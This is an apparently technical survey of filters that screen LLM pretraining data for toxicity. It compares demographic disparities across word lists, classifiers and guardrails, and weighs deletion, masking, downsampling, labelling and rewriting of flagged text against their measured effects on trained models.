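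These error rates are much higher than a developer should expect on ordinary web pages, because HateCheck's sentences are deliberately hard to classify. The guardrails were also used outside their normal purpose, which is screening requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems and so has an interest in showing that existing ones fail.

### Whom seven filters removed from Common Crawl

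Stranisci and Hardmeier measured what filters remove from actual web text. They took five samples from Common Crawl and looked up the gender and origin of the people named in them, about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then ran seven filters and calculated the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
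|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Refined Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

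The first five filters, which look for harmful language, each had their highest removal rate for one of the two groups of women. Some of the gaps are trivial, such as the difference of about four mentions per sample between Western women and Western men under Perspective. The gaps for the Shutterstock list, the fastText classifier and profanity-check are larger.

The two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a reference collection, reversed the pattern and removed more mentions of men. They were also poor at removing abuse, since both kept a larger share of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The OpenWebText filter kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. The Wikipedia filter kept at least 90.5% of flagged sentences (the paper also gives this figure as 93.5%) and 85% of all sentences.

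Removal rates can make a filter's effect on the corpus look larger than it is. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions in the unfiltered sources and, by calculation from the table, 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The OpenWebText filter would raise their share to 24.7%.

Filtering could still matter a lot for particular subjects. Among the Western women whom the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five for the samples as a whole. Among the post-colonial women removed, "model" rose into the top five. Part of the gender gap therefore comes from removing pornography, which a developer may well intend. The benchmark can't show how large that part is, and it covers only named people in the researchers' database.

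The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so a developer who switches from one to the other removes largely different text.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published a wider audit. They looked for words for gender and regional origin as well as named people, and compared four filters (the two word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) with three guardrails (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model).

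MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappas with them were only 0.34 and 0.30. Of the filters, the Shutterstock list agreed most with the guardrails, with kappas of 0.25 to 0.50, while the other three agreed with them only weakly. Some disagreement is expected because the systems look for different things. On text that every filter had passed, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy.

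These are the flag rates by group:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Refined Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
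| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The Shutterstock list does not remove 77% of all sentences about transgender people. The team calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and this selection can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
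|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the word list | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged only by other filters | 20 | 3 |
| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 50% | 77% |
| Word list's share of all sentences | 2% | 1% |

The word list flags group A twice as often as group B, although it seems harsher on group B. How the sentences were selected also affects the guardrails' rates, because a group's flagged sentences may be mostly sexual or mostly political, depending on which filter flagged them.

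The published figures are also inconsistent. If every sentence triggered at least one filter, the four filter rates for a group must add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 76.9%. The flagged and unflagged sets together contain 329,869 sentences, but the paper gives their total as 308,308. The rates may therefore describe a different set of sentences from the one the paper describes.

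The direction of the result for women is still credible, because the earlier benchmark counted all mentions and found a similar gap for the Shutterstock list. That benchmark had no separate figures for transgender people, so the result for them needs a new test on unselected sentences.

The largest gap was for Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region's people, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. Stranisci's team interpret the high rates as the erasure of a marginalised group. But a 99% rate from a list of mostly sexual words suggests that many of the sentences came from a few kinds of page, such as pornography sites that use nationalities as categories. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they are calculated as if each sentence were independent, even if hundreds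 come from the same site. Reading a sample of the pages would show whether this is the cause.

The audit also looked for harmful text that the filters had missed. Of 257,210 sentences that every filter had passed, MD-Judge classed 2,948 (1.1%) under representation and toxicity. These are only possible cases of missed abuse, because the paper reports no separate human check of them and the human annotators disagreed with most guardrail verdicts elsewhere in the audit.

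The two annotators, linguistics students who judged 500 sentences, would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails had flagged. For example, they wanted to keep a sentence about how to examine a wart, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping text were practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54). They cited hate speech or discrimination as a reason for removal in only 14 cases.

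The audit does not show that nearly nine tenths of what filters remove is harmless, because its sample over-represents sentences on which the systems disagreed and so contains too few clear cases of abuse, which several systems would flag. The students also kept most of the sentences that no system had flagged. Their agreement figures imply that the two agreed on removing only about 9% of the whole sample. If the audit counted a sentence as removed only when both chose to remove it, they kept about 91% of the sample, and a flag barely predicted their decision.

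Their standard also wasn't entirely consistent. They chose to remove some advertisements for sexual services because the texts objectified sex workers, but to keep others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A larger and more varied group of annotators, reviewing a random sample of flagged text, would give a far better estimate of precision.

### Auditing flag rates by group

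A developer can avoid the audit's selection problem by drawing a random sample of sentences about each group before any filter runs. People then label the sample, and the developer calculates false positives and misses separately for each group. Counting only one kind of error can be misleading. In the table of languages above, the word list flagged nothing in Hindi, so it appears to treat Hindi perfectly if one counts only false positives.

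The samples need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many sentences per group:

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between flag rates of 10% and 20% takes a calculated 196 sentences per group, which matches the figure of about 200 that Sabadin's team obtained by simulation. Pretraining filters usually have much lower flag rates, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 sentences per group.

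Comparing many groups creates another problem, because their measured error rates will differ by chance even if their true rates are the same. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with a true error rate of 10%. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per group and 4.6 with 400. They recommend randomly reassigning the results among the groups many times and checking whether the observed gap is larger than the gaps this produces.

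After an audit of this kind finds a bias, the developer still has to change the filter and run the audit again.

### Dialect tests

A paired test compares a filter's scores for the same content in different dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes one for the filters that screen prompts to image generators:

1. Take harmful prompts in standard American English.
2. Have a language model translate them into African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English.
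3. Have a different model translate each version back.
4. Compare the result with the original, using two toxicity scorers and one measure of meaning.
5. Run the filter on all versions and compare its decisions.

The back-translation helps catch versions that became ruder or changed meaning. The researchers also used harmless captions, which a developer would need for measuring false positives.

Machine translation may leave out the worst examples, because the translating model refused some prompts and the team kept only those it had translated into all five dialects. A model may also exaggerate a dialect. Native speakers who read C4 texts for Deas and colleagues judged that 51% of those with features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from corporate social media accounts. Sentences written or checked by native speakers make a better test,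 though they cost more.

### Better labels and balanced training data

Sap's team tested a cheap way to improve labels. They asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the likely dialect of each tweet or the likely race of its author. This changed the share of ratings that said a tweet in African American English could offend someone:

| Information given to annotators | "Yes" | "Maybe" | "No" |
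|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

The effect is sizeable for a change in the instructions. But Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. They also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show whether the improved labels would produce a better filter.

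Balanced data addresses sampling bias. In the example with "Muslim", the developer would add harmless comments containing the word until the toxic share fell from 40% to 5%. If the data started with 400 toxic and 600 harmless comments, this would take 7,000 more. The word alone would then no longer raise the score. HateCheck suggests that this can work, since the models did well on harmless swearing, which was common in their training data, and worse on reclaimed slurs. That evidence is indirect, however, and Xu and colleagues described the methods available in 2021 for removing bias from classifiers as still far from perfect.

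Another idea is to give the classifier information about the author. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) estimated from tweets and user profiles whether authors belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, to help detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The method did no better than an ordinary BERT-type model. Most web pages have no user profile, and guessing people's sexuality raises a privacy problem.

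A more capable model can also help. In nine of the eleven languages Sabadin's team tested, average AUC rose from 0.65 with the small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one. But AUC barely changed in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between languages grew.

### Review by affected groups

Members of a group can correct mistakes that outsiders make about its language. The three reviewers in Deas's study were native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics. They agreed well on whether a text had features of the dialect (kappa 0.75) and whether a native speaker had probably written it (kappa 0.62).

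The raters agreed much less about what a model should learn from. Kappa was 0.19 for whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate and about zero for whether it reinforced a stereotype. Still, they judged that C4's word list had removed many inappropriate and stereotyped texts, so restoring everything that a biased filter like this removed would bring some of that material back. They also rated 28.9% of the remaining texts as inappropriate.

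People also disagree about reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts that contained a slur against their own group. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. The annotators didn't know who had written the posts or to whom, and a filter also lacks this information when it screens a web page.

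The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so other members of these communities might agree with one another more or less than the participants did. But a developer can't treat one or two people's answers as the group's view, and a majority vote would also hide the disagreement. It makes more sense to rely on reviewers from these communities for questions of fact, such as what a phrase means in a dialect, and to record the split when they disagree about whether a text belongs in the training data.

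## Deleting, rebalancing, labelling or rewriting flagged text

A developer whose filter has flagged a text can do more than delete it. Suppose a classifier flags the second sentence of this invented post from a local forum:

A screening filter might flag this example passage for its slur against Poles: "The bakery on Mill Road has new owners. They're Polish, and Poles are filthy thieves. Their rye bread is excellent. It sells out by noon."

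| Action | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing |
| Delete the sentence | The other three sentences |
| Mask tokens | The whole post, but without learning to predict "filthy thieves" |
| Downsample | The whole post, but only a few of the many posts like it |
| Attach a label | "This is a toxic post", followed by the whole post |
| Rewrite | The post with a milder second sentence, such as "They're Polish, and some customers distrust them" |
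| Add counterexamples | The whole post, plus copies of friendly sentences about Danish bakers with "Danish" changed to "Polish" |

### Deleting the document or the sentence

Deleting a whole post because of one insult also removes the harmless sentences around it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter, about 212 million tokens in all, and scored each sentence with Dolma's own classifier. Clearly toxic sentences (scores above 0.99) contained 34 million tokens, while clearly harmless ones (below 0.0001) contained 97 million. If the scores are right, deleting these documents would discard almost three tokens of clearly harmless text for every token of clearly toxic text.

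A very strict threshold removes enough text to weaken the model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a model trained only on documents with toxicity scores up to 0.05 predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Deleting only the flagged sentence keeps most of the post but loses the harmless fact that the owners are Polish. Cutting just the words "and Poles are filthy thieves" would keep that fact, but it requires a classifier that can locate the insult within the sentence.

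### Masking individual tokens

A language model in training has the same loss as a classifier, −ln(p), for each token it predicts. Loss masking sets this to zero for flagged tokens:

loss = −Σ (1 − mᵢ) ln(pᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if token i is flagged and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "filthy" a probability of 0.02 and "thieves" 0.10. Ordinary training would add losses of 3.9 and 2.3 and raise both probabilities. Masking removes both losses. The model still uses the words as context when it predicts "Their rye bread is excellent", so it can learn what tends to follow an insult without learning to produce one.

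A stricter version, token removal, also replaces the flagged words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them, but the rest of the sentence then makes less sense.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared both versions with deleting whole documents. To study how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, they used medicine as a safe stand-in and aimed for a model that knew little medicine but as much biology as possible. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Their classifier read the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

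Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents because the model lost less of its knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Among the largest models, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as one trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents performed only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. A developer could therefore probably avoid labelling individual tokens by starting from sentence labels like those behind IBM's detectors.

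The benefit of removing tokens may be much smaller for hate and abuse than for medicine. Medical text has its own vocabulary, so removing it leaves the model with few examples to learn from. "Filthy" and "thieves" appear in many harmless texts and become insults when applied to Poles. After later training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which wouldn't work for toxicity because the model has already seen the words elsewhere.

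Wang and colleagues tested masking on toxic text itself. They took OLMo 1B shortly before the end of pretraining and mixed the Reddit documents into its last four billion tokens, with the documents making up about 5% of the mix. A model trained on them with masking became better at recognising toxicity than one trained normally, and it produced much less toxic text. But their classifier scored whole sentences, so the experiment did not test masking single words. In the bakery post, the classifier would have masked "They're Polish" too.

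They also tried penalising flagged tokens with a loss of −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. The loss is 0.1 when p is 0.10 and 2.3 when p is 0.90, so training pushes the probability down. A false positive, however, can teach the model to avoid harmless language. Even though they penalised only sentences that scored above 0.99, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking.

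### Downsampling and regard balancing

Downsampling keeps flagged text but includes less of it. It suits demographic bias, which depends on how often a portrayal occurs.

Udagawa and colleagues used it for regard balancing. Their pipeline had already labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the group it mentions. They then removed negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. If M is the number of positive and neutral sentences and c is the cap, the number of negative sentences a developer can keep is

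kept = cM / (1 − c)

Suppose a group has 100,000 sentences, of which 20,000 are negative. If negative sentences can make up at most 1% of the group after deletion, the developer can keep 808 of them alongside the 80,000 other sentences and has to delete the remaining 19,192.

The team measured how this changed the probability that a sentence about a group contains a given word:

| Group | Word | Probability after balancing, relative to before |
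|---|---|---|
| Arab | terrorist | 46% |
| Arab | assaults | 26% |
| White | supremacist | 19% |
| White | racists | 18% |
| Arab | generosity, hospitality | up to 112% |

The association of "terrorist" with "Arab" fell by just over half. Most of the remaining cases are probably sentences that the classifier rated neutral or positive, such as a report that an Arab leader had condemned a terrorist attack. "Generosity" and "hospitality" became relatively more common because there were fewer sentences about Arabs overall. Their rise to 112% implies that balancing removed at least a tenth of those sentences.

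Some decrease in the negative words was inevitable, because the researchers picked words that often appeared in negative sentences and then deleted most of the negative sentences. They did not train a language model on the balanced data, citing the cost, so the experiment shows that the dataset changed but not whether a model would produce fewer stereotypes.

Regard balancing can also remove accurate reports of racism. The researchers' example of a sentence to downsample describes three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. Balancing also makes the groups that people insult most often rarer in the data. In the example above, the group would lose 19% of its mentions, while a group with 5% negative sentences would lose only about 4%.

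A developer could reach the same 1% without deleting anything by repeating the positive and neutral sentences. But the group with 20,000 negative sentences would then need 1.98 million others, so each of the 80,000 available would have to appear about 25 times. A higher cap, such as 10%, would require less deletion or repetition.

### Adding counterexamples with group terms swapped

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of existing sentences in which one group's name replaces another's. Suppose a dataset has 80 sentences about male engineers and 20 about female ones. Copying each sentence with the gender swapped gives 100 of each:

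| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 80 | 20 |
| Swapped copies | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Adding a copy of the text with the gendered words swapped deletes nothing and makes every other word occur equally often with both groups, but it doubles the length of the dataset. With seven groups, as in IBM's list of races and ethnicities, a full set of swaps would make the dataset seven times as long.

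It is better to swap group names in friendly or neutral sentences than in the bakery post, where a copy that says "Danes are filthy thieves" would make the dataset more balanced but double the abuse. If 30 of 1,000 sentences about Poles mention theft, compared with 10 of 1,000 about Danes, adding 2,000 sentences about Poles that don't mention theft would bring both rates to 1%. Unlike downsampling, this also makes the group appear more often in the data.

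Automatically swapping one group for another can create false statements and nonsense. Replacing "Poland" with "Denmark" in "Marie Curie was born in Poland" makes the sentence false. A program that swaps "she" and "he" may also produce a sentence in which a man gives birth. The method works best where the group is irrelevant to the rest of the sentence, as in most job descriptions. A person should check a sample of the results.

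### Attaching a toxicity label

A developer can keep all flagged text and label it for training. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" marker before each document in a random sample and continued GPT-2's pretraining on that sample. They then put the "nontoxic" marker before each prompt to steer the model towards harmless text.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, developed two versions of this at Nvidia and trained models with them from scratch. MEDA adds a score, such as "toxicity: 0.5". INST adds a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post". The procedure was as follows:

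1. Split the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and score each one with Perspective.
2. Attach the toxic label to 90% of the samples that score 0.5 or more.
3. Attach the non-toxic label to samples that score below 0.1 (half of them in MEDA, 90% in INST).
4. Leave all other samples unchanged.
5. When someone uses the finished model, put the non-toxic label before the prompt.

About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or more. Leaving some samples at both ends of the scale unlabelled helps the model handle unlabelled text.

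The team measured toxicity probability, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. INST reduced it by 61% on average compared with ordinary training, while replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by 17%. But INST's result depended on putting the non-toxic label before the prompt. Without the label, its reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, or about 7%, which is less than replacement achieved.

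The form of the label also mattered. MEDA gives every sample above the threshold the same value, 0.5, even if its score is 0.8. When Prabhumoye and colleagues instead used scores to two decimal places in their smallest model, the reduction dropped from 36% to 7%. Perhaps each value appeared too rarely for the model to learn what it meant.

Labels have a serious drawback, which the team acknowledge. Anyone can make the model produce toxic text on purpose by putting the toxic label before a prompt. A company can block this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it releases the weights. The team also used Perspective both to supply the labels and to score the output, a practice that Hartmann and colleagues criticise.

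More recently, *Safety Pretraining* (Sam and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar technique. A special marker flags harmful examples during pretraining, so that the model associates the marker with harm. A search method called SafeBeam can then use this association to steer the model's output. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that keeping toxic text in the corpus can also make toxicity easier to suppress after training.

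### Rewriting the text

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse and keep everything else. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines the task as producing a text that meets a chosen criterion, such as containing no toxic language, while changing the original as little as possible.

The rewrite can also add information, and Sam and colleagues describe two ways to do this in *Safety Pretraining*. One keeps the useful facts but adds context that explains why the material is harmful. The bakery post, for example, might be rewritten to say that some people repeat a false stereotype about Poles. The other turns the most harmful texts into conversations in which somebody makes a harmful request and the model refuses, so that it learns during pretraining to refuse.

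Rewriting needs far more computation than the other actions because a language model has to generate the text again. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a whole dataset takes at most about a third of the computation of a full training run on it. Generating a token takes roughly one pass through the model, while training on it takes that pass plus a second one that needs about twice as much computation. Rewriting only the 3% of documents that a filter has flagged would therefore take about 1% of the computation of a training run, and less with a smaller model.

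A smaller model may change too much, however. When Jiang and colleagues used rewriting to remove personal information, their smaller models found nearly as much of it as the largest one but altered many more harmless numbers. A similar error in toxicity rewriting would change harmless sentences.

### A rewriting pipeline step by step

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe a pipeline that combines several safeguards:

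1. **Prompt.** An instruction tells Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, to turn harmful content into acceptable text.
2. **Contrast.** A much smaller model, fine-tuned on hate speech, reads the same input. Wherever it favours a word more strongly than the main model does, the pipeline can make the main model less likely to choose that word.
3. **Candidates.** The pipeline produces three rewrites at each of six temperatures, 18 in all. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.
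4. **Ranking.** The pipeline scores each candidate for non-toxicity and for similarity to the original, and keeps the best one.

The contrast step works one token at a time. It first measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, a quantity δ, and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If δ is 0.1, α is 0.09. If δ is 1, α is 0.41. The strength determines how many words the pipeline suppresses, from ten up to half the vocabulary. It also determines how strongly:

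new score = main model's score − α × |toxic model's score|

These are raw scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the main model gives "filthy" a score of 6, the toxic model gives it 8, and α is 0.41, the new score is about 2.7. This cuts the word's odds against any unsuppressed word to about 4% of what they were. When the two models' predictions are nearly the same, the step changes little, so ordinary parts of the sentence mostly remain.

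The ranking uses a weighted average:

score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is the toxicity score from Detoxify, an open classifier, and s is the similarity between the meanings of the two texts, as measured by another model. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. With invented values for t and s, four rewrites of the flagged sentence might score as follows:

| Candidate | t | s | Score |
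|---|---|---|---|
| They're Polish, and Poles are thieves. | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| They're Polish, and Poles are not very honest. | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.885 |
| They're Polish, and some customers distrust them. | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.865 |
| They're Polish. | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.825 |

The second candidate scores better, although it makes nearly the same hostile claim in politer words. This is because the claim is part of the original meaning, so keeping it raises the similarity score.

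The published examples have the same problem. In one, the pipeline replaced a slur for Jews but kept the claim that Jews have taken control. In another, it turned a threat to stab a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly". In a third, it changed a complaint about foreigners to "Foreigners just don't bother me". A toxicity classifier would probably score all three rewrites lower than the originals, but only the third removes the hostility, and it does so by reversing the writer's meaning.

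Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, on 640 rewritten texts from a hate-speech dataset. They report a toxicity probability of 0.18 for the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.54 for the unmodified model and 0.42 for the best earlier methods they tested. On abuse about disability, a category they had left out of the rewritten texts, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

A separate test, with no more than three candidates per text, shows that the contrast step did most of the work for this model:

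| Steps used | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified GPT2-XL) | 0.54 |
| Prompt only | 0.48 |
| Prompt and ranking | 0.48 |
| Prompt and contrast | 0.26 |
| Prompt, contrast and ranking | 0.28 |

For larger models, the prompt alone produced most of the reduction. Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with the prompt, and to 0.13 when the contrast step was added. The contrast step also added almost nothing when a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting. A developer with a capable rewriting model might therefore skip the contrast step.

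The results are promising but probably overstate the benefit. The researchers used Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to score the models' output, so the pipeline favoured text that this classifier rates well. They also counted how often 50 words typical of the original texts appeared in the output, and found a 40% drop. That check does not depend on Detoxify, but the list includes ordinary words such as "think", "good" and "love".

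The experiment also provides little evidence about pretraining, because the models were already pretrained. The output became less varied too, with about half as many distinct word pairs relative to its length.

### Choosing an action

Developers can choose a different action for each level of severity. Arnett and colleagues proposed adding a content warning to historical texts that are mildly toxic and rewriting those that are most toxic.

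The filter's precision also matters. If two thirds of the flagged documents are harmless, deletion loses them and rewriting alters them needlessly. Labelling leaves the text intact but teaches the model that harmless text is toxic.

| Action | Cost | Information lost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Very low once the text has scores | The whole page, including its harmless sentences | Pages that are mostly abuse, when other text is plentiful |
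| Delete the sentence | Very low | Any facts in the sentence, and some context | Long pages with isolated abuse |
| Mask tokens | A finer classifier and a change to the training code | Little with loss masking, more with removal | Models that must recognise abuse without producing it |
| Downsample by regard | Classifiers for groups and regard | Most negative sentences, including reports of racism | Large corpora with skewed portrayals of groups |
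| Attach a toxicity label | Low, but every prompt needs the label | None | Models whose prompts the company controls |
| Rewrite | The highest, since a model generates new text | Tone, and sometimes meaning | Small, valuable collections and fine-tuning data |
| Add swapped counterexamples | More text to train on, plus checks for errors | None, but swaps can add false statements | Text in which the group is irrelevant, such as job descriptions |

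## How screening changes the trained model

Researchers measure the effect of screening by training one model on screened data and another on unscreened data, then comparing them. Pretraining is expensive, so few teams have done this, and they have mostly used small models. They have also measured different things. Some counted how often a model writes toxic text, while others tested how well it recognises toxic text, how biased it is towards stereotypes or how many questions it answers correctly. Some tested the base model, others the model after further training.

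### Removing pages above a toxicity threshold

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch to study the effects of data choices. To test toxicity filtering, they took a version of C4 without its word-list filter, scored each document's toxicity with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, trying five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

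Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. To measure the first effect, the team generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and scored them with Perspective. To measure the second, they fine-tuned each model on three labelled datasets of hateful or offensive text and calculated its AUC. The model trained with the inverse filter recognised toxicity best on all three. A developer building a model to moderate comments therefore has a reason to keep toxic text in the corpus.

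The team also fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 datasets. These are the average changes compared with the model trained on all the data:

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
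| Lowest quality, stricter filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the 2.7% loss may be due to training on less text overall. They did not train a model on C4 with a random 24% removed, which would have shown whether this was the cause.

The amount of text removed does not seem to fully explain the results. The stricter quality filter removed slightly more text and still improved them. The training settings also imply that every model was trained on about 185 billion tokens, whatever the size of its dataset, so the model with the full 226 billion tokens did not use all of its data, and the one with 171 billion repeated only about 8% of its text.

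The filter may also have removed good writing. Documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document. In the Pile, another corpus the team studied, books had more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also scored higher for quality. This overlap may help explain why the quality filters increased toxic output.

Each of these models comes from a single training run. Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the models' output, which may make the filtered models look less toxic than they are.

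### A filter that removed little text

Ngo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2021 with models of 355 million parameters. They wrote sentences typical of racist or nationalist rhetoric and used a language model to estimate how likely each sentence was to follow a given document. If the estimate was high for any of the sentences, they removed the document. This filter and a word list together removed 3.7% of the dataset.

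Models trained on the remaining text had lower maximum toxicity scores than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with the word list. The model trained on unfiltered text was still the best at predicting the text in two standard benchmarks, and the model trained on text filtered only with the word list was the worst. In a separate pair of smaller models, filtering with the word list reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 49.0% to 46.2%.

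The team suspected that the benchmarks rewarded toxicity, because 2.3% of the examples in one of them contained listed words. But the unfiltered model still scored higher after they removed such examples from the tests.

The filter made the models less toxic even though it was imprecise. Reviewers judged 83% of the documents it proposed to remove harmless and 9% harmful, compared with 0.7% harmful among those it proposed to keep.

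### Adding toxic text on purpose

Unlike the other two teams, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a developer later makes the model less toxic, as most developers do before release. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They held the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, varying the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

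They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes:

1. Run the model on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless.
2. For each attention head (a component that passes information between words), train a simple classifier called a probe to tell the two kinds of text apart from the head's activity.
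3. Choose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. While the model writes, shift the activity of those heads in the non-toxic direction.

The researchers scored the output with Perspective on prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns 13 minority groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic:

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
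|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic, although the difference after supervised fine-tuning was only about two points. The result for preference training matters most in practice because preference training is a standard step in building chatbots.

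The steering results need more care because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the average loss of the 4chan model from 2.62 to 3.23. In terms of perplexity, that is a rise from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison uses settings at which the two models lose about the same amount of general ability:

| Model and steering | Loss on ordinary text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
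|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| No 4chan, strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

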